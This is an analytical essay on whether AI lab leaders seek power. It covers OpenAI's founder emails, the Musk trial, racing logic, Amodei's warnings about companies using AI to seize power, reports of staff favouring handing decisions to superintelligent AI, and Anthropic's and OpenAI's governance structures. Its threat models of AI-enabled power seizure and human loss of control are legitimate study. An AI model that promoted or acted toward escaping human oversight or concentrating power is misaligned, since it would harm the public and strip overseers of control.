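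Brockman and Sutskever objected on 20 September in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly everything.) They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship. For the same reason, they told Musk it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They weren't accusing him of planning to become one. He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him.

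They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They offered to give up their own equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

The email is fairly strong evidence of what the two men really thought, because sending it risked their relationship with their main funder and they admitted they had been afraid to raise the subject. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and did so while fighting Musk in court.

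The founders wrote much less about governments. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a "Government project", with question marks for the date. He didn't explain whether OpenAI would hand its work to the state or lead a state-funded programme. Six months later he wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to stay a nonprofit, work harder on safety and give the government "trusted, unbiased policy advice".

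Anyone who suspects labs of using safety to gain influence could quote that email. But in the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity and that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He seems to have believed in the ideals and also noticed that they were useful.

### What the trial added

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said maybe it should pass to his children. KION reported that Altman also doubted Musk would step back as promised, because in Altman's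 experience leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

Altman was a defendant describing a conversation from nearly nine years before, so the remark about the children deserves some caution. A 2017 email quoted by PC Gamer supports the main point. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, wrote to Musk that the others' non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI.

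Brockman testified that the mission was his top priority, but he had written in his journal about how best to make himself a billion dollars, according to Local News Matters. His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. The journal suggests that his motive was at least partly commercial, which is different from wanting to rule.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the court never decided whether the founders had betrayed the mission. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said of what drives the industry, "It's power" (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). In the emails, the founders fight over who would control a technology they expected to change the world, but none of them proposes controlling a government.

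### How fear of a dictator becomes a reason to seek power

The founders' fear leads easily to an argument for racing. They could reason that someone will build AGI, and that whoever controls it might be able to dominate everyone else. They wouldn't abuse that power, but their rivals might, so they should build it first. They could sincerely believe all of this and still end up pursuing the power they feared.

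Suppose three founders each see a 2% chance that they would abuse AGI themselves and a 20% chance that each of the others would. Each concludes that he ought to win, so three companies race instead of one. An outsider who trusted the founders' views of one another would put the chance of abuse at 20% for all three.

Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared Google. He demanded control of OpenAI and later founded xAI. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries when he writes that an authoritarian state must not be the first to have AI that builds better AI.

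The fear may be justified, and beating a would-be dictator might be right. But under this argument there is no point at which the winner should stop, because next year there will probably be another rival to stay ahead of. There is also nobody who can tell the winner that he was wrong about himself.

In November 2023 Amodei rejected a proposed merger of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading labs, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). OpenAI's board had just fired Altman and had reportedly approached Amodei about replacing him. Rejecting the merger may suggest that Amodei didn't want control of AI above all else, but it may simply have been prudent, because OpenAI was close to falling apart at the time.

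### Amodei on companies like his own

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, listed the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He called it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position to name the companies. They control data centres, train the best models, know most about using them and, in some cases, reach hundreds of millions of people daily. He thought they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what a company would need to do to set up an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious, but he thought a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers.

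Amodei wrote that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, probably isn't adequate for AI companies. He suggested that companies might publicly promise not to:

- build or stockpile military hardware privately
- let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability
- use their AI products as propaganda.

The warning is some evidence of sincerity, because it was somewhat against his interest to give regulators and critics a reason to distrust his own company. But he risked fairly little, because he ranked companies last of the four and suggested the promises without making them binding on Anthropic.

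He went further on CBS in September, the day after he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", his call for the industry to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that Amodei preferred joint governance to control by one government. The interviewer asked whether he would give the technology to the government. "To the right combination of governments," he answered, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she asked whether he would hand over the company, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he said would take years.

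That answer leaves Amodei as one of the people who judge, for now, which governments are fit to have a say. His worry about a single government is reasonable, especially after the administration tried to punish Anthropic over its Pentagon contract. But an executive who intended to keep control could give the same answer, because the right combination of governments might never form.

### The Axios report and the "god in a box" slide

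In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among "some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to such systems. Their reasoning, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that once an AI system can demonstrably prevent more deaths than any person could, refusing to let it decide begins to look irrational or even unethical.

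Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei said that AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to human assistants. That year he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using judgments derived from human values. But he has said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

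The most striking item was a slide, several years old, that described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It would be important evidence if Amodei wrote it as a serious plan. Mills says only that litigation revealed the slide, and links to a post on X without naming the case. The slide may have come from Anthropic's dispute with authors over pirated books, in which a judge unsealed some very candid company documents. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* quotes a 2024 plan for scanning and destroying books ("We don't want it to be known that we are working on this"), but it doesn't mention the slide.

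Nobody has publicly established who wrote the slide, who saw it or whether it was a joke. The wording is odd as a plan, because AI researchers use "in a box" for a system that people keep confined, and confinement would make it hard for the AI to rule. The phrase also puts the AI, not Anthropic, in charge. An email in which the founders discussed the slide approvingly would make it much stronger evidence.

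Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Mills (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* as writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed handing governance to AI but thought that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software could be desirable. He also thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds more AI. He made these statements publicly on a day when his company's shares had fallen below their offer price, so they don't reveal much about his private views, but they roughly agree with what he had written before the controversy.

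Amodei's rivals also had something to gain. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused some chief executives of repeating such slogans without making their products any different. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans.

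A government can hand decisions to AI without giving a company control over the government. Suppose a city lets an AI system time its traffic lights. If the council can inspect the system, change its goals and switch it off, the council still governs the traffic. If only the supplier can do these things, the supplier has gained some power over the city. If nobody can, both the council and the supplier have lost control.

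Even if Mills's sources are right, the views they describe are not a plan for Anthropic to rule. An employee who thinks a superintelligent system should make its own decisions wants Anthropic to give up power along with everyone else. The danger is that a company could keep control of such a system and present its own decisions as the AI's impartial judgment. Governments could guard against that by insisting on being able to inspect and replace any model they rely on.

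### Democratic consent

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, thought Amodei's answer missed the main problem, that the public never agreed to the building of machines meant to replace human labour. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day help write Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow.

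Lovely's best point is that joint governance by democracies will probably arrive after the technology it is supposed to govern, if both of Amodei's estimates are right. Amodei thinks AI much smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could be one or two years away, but that joint governance would be "the work of years".

One answer is that democracies don't usually vote on inventions in advance. People may build what the law allows, and legislators can restrict it later. This approach works badly for recursive self-improvement, which might be impossible to reverse by the time a legislature acts. Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say.

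Other parts of his argument are weaker. He says the public would vote against building such machines, but cites no poll. He also writes that Amodei apparently wouldn't accept being fully subordinate to any government, although Anthropic suspended its best models for nearly three weeks in June when the US government restricted them. The objection about consent also applies to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

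### The pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company plans to manage the dangers of its models. It originally committed Anthropic to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version, which dropped the unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Zvi lists this change among Nathan Calvin's complaints.

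The company gave its usual reason, that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, it suggested that a slowdown could be good if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

Anthropic would have had to keep its old promise whatever its rivals did, but its new offer requires nothing of the company until they accept. Conditional offers can be sensible; countries negotiating over weapons, for example, rarely disarm alone. But the old promise would have mattered most when it was hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition was intensifying.

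Critics infer that Anthropic will drop any promise that threatens its lead, and the MisAnthropic Statement accuses it of having "quietly weakened" its pledges. Critics also point to an earlier case, in which Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models. Moskovitz may have misunderstood, or Amodei may have changed his mind, but either explanation suggests that Amodei's spoken assurances are not very dependable.

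The record isn't all retreat. In November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't have done that, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time.

Dropping the promise is good evidence that competition can override Anthropic's commitments, but not that the company wants to control governments, because an ordinary company trying to keep up would have dropped it too. It also makes outside restraints more important, since Amodei and his colleagues can't be relied on to restrain themselves.

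### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's filing for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders very little say. Control depends mainly on two special shares:

| Who | What they can do | How their power could end |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one Class T share | Elect and remove a majority of the board | It has no end date, but Anthropic's rules allow for amendment |
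| The seven founders, through Founder LLC, with one Class F share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats | It ends once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| Holders of ordinary Class A shares | Cast the other 49.9% | They would gain control of those matters if the Class F share ended |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can decide how to use the LLC's 50.1% of the vote. Each founder also owns ordinary shares and was due to hold about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the sale, carrying 1.6% of the total vote, according to figures in Financial Express. Voting together, the seven would have about 61% of the vote with about 22% of the Class A stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but could do so and keep the 50.1%.

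Amodei can't control this bloc alone. Even with the vote of his sister Daniela, the company's president, he would need two more founders to win. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Musk holds the power himself. But the seven founders have worked together for years, and none of them needs to worry about losing an election to an outsider.

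The trust is the only body inside the company that can replace most of the directors against the founders' wishes. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees could have Amodei fired by electing directors willing to do it. The trust is meant to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, who are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Nobody outside the company has yet seen them overrule the founders, so it is hard to know whether they would.

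The trustees' independence also has limits. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and under the original arrangement they choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies, the founders' 61% would supply much of the required vote.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She also chairs the board. The trust can still replace directors, but one of the leaders the board supervises has a role in choosing them.

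Anthropic has planned for both special shares to disappear. Once the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

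Anthropic's structure does fairly well by the standard that Brockman and Sutskever set for Musk in 2017, because no single founder could become a dictator simply by choosing to, and the trustees could remove most of the board. Brockman and Sutskever also offered to make themselves easy to fire, and Anthropic's structure does less well by that standard.

### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's directors fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and Altman had helped design the structure that let them act. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

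Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors that the same thing couldn't happen there. He may have been right about the legal details, but Anthropic's employees also hold valuable shares and could threaten to leave. If the directors chosen by the trustees fired Amodei and most of the researchers left with him, the directors would control a company with little left in it.

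OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about a quarter in a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint its directors. But according to Fortune (2026), the change left the nonprofit board without sole control of the business. The two boards had nearly the same members at first, which made it harder for the foundation to act as an independent check.

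OpenAI has one outside check that Anthropic's trust lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's reorganisation proceed. Both officials are elected, while voters have no say over Anthropic's trustees. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's public benefit duty a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, but OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation too.

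### Freedom from shareholders

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find that a finished model is dangerous, and holding it back for a year would cost $20 billion. In an ordinary company, investors might replace the directors with people who would release it. Anthropic's investors can't do that, and the company warned them in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict even with its long-term financial interests. Strategic partners also have minimal voting rights, which makes it harder for a large technology company to take over Anthropic through its investment.

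The same protection would apply if the leaders made a bad decision. Suppose they spent the $20 billion on a campaign to make governments dependent on Claude, on terms that lost money but gave Anthropic political power. Shareholders would have good reason to object, but the founders could outvote them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or force a merger.

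Shareholders are a limited check because they tend to resist a grab for power that loses money but may welcome a profitable one. The East India Company's shareholders mostly accepted conquest while it produced dividends, and it was Parliament that eventually took India away from the Company. Giving Anthropic's investors more votes would therefore protect the public better from an unprofitable plan to dominate a government than from a profitable one.

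Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects the public less than the name suggests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public mission. Someone harmed by Claude could bring an ordinary lawsuit, but couldn't use this law to make the directors weigh the public's interests properly.

Governments can still overrule everyone in the structure, and the founders' 50.1% gives them no vote in those decisions. Congress could pass a law that binds both the trustees and the founders, and a court could halt a product. In June, export controls halted one without the consent of the trustees or the founders.
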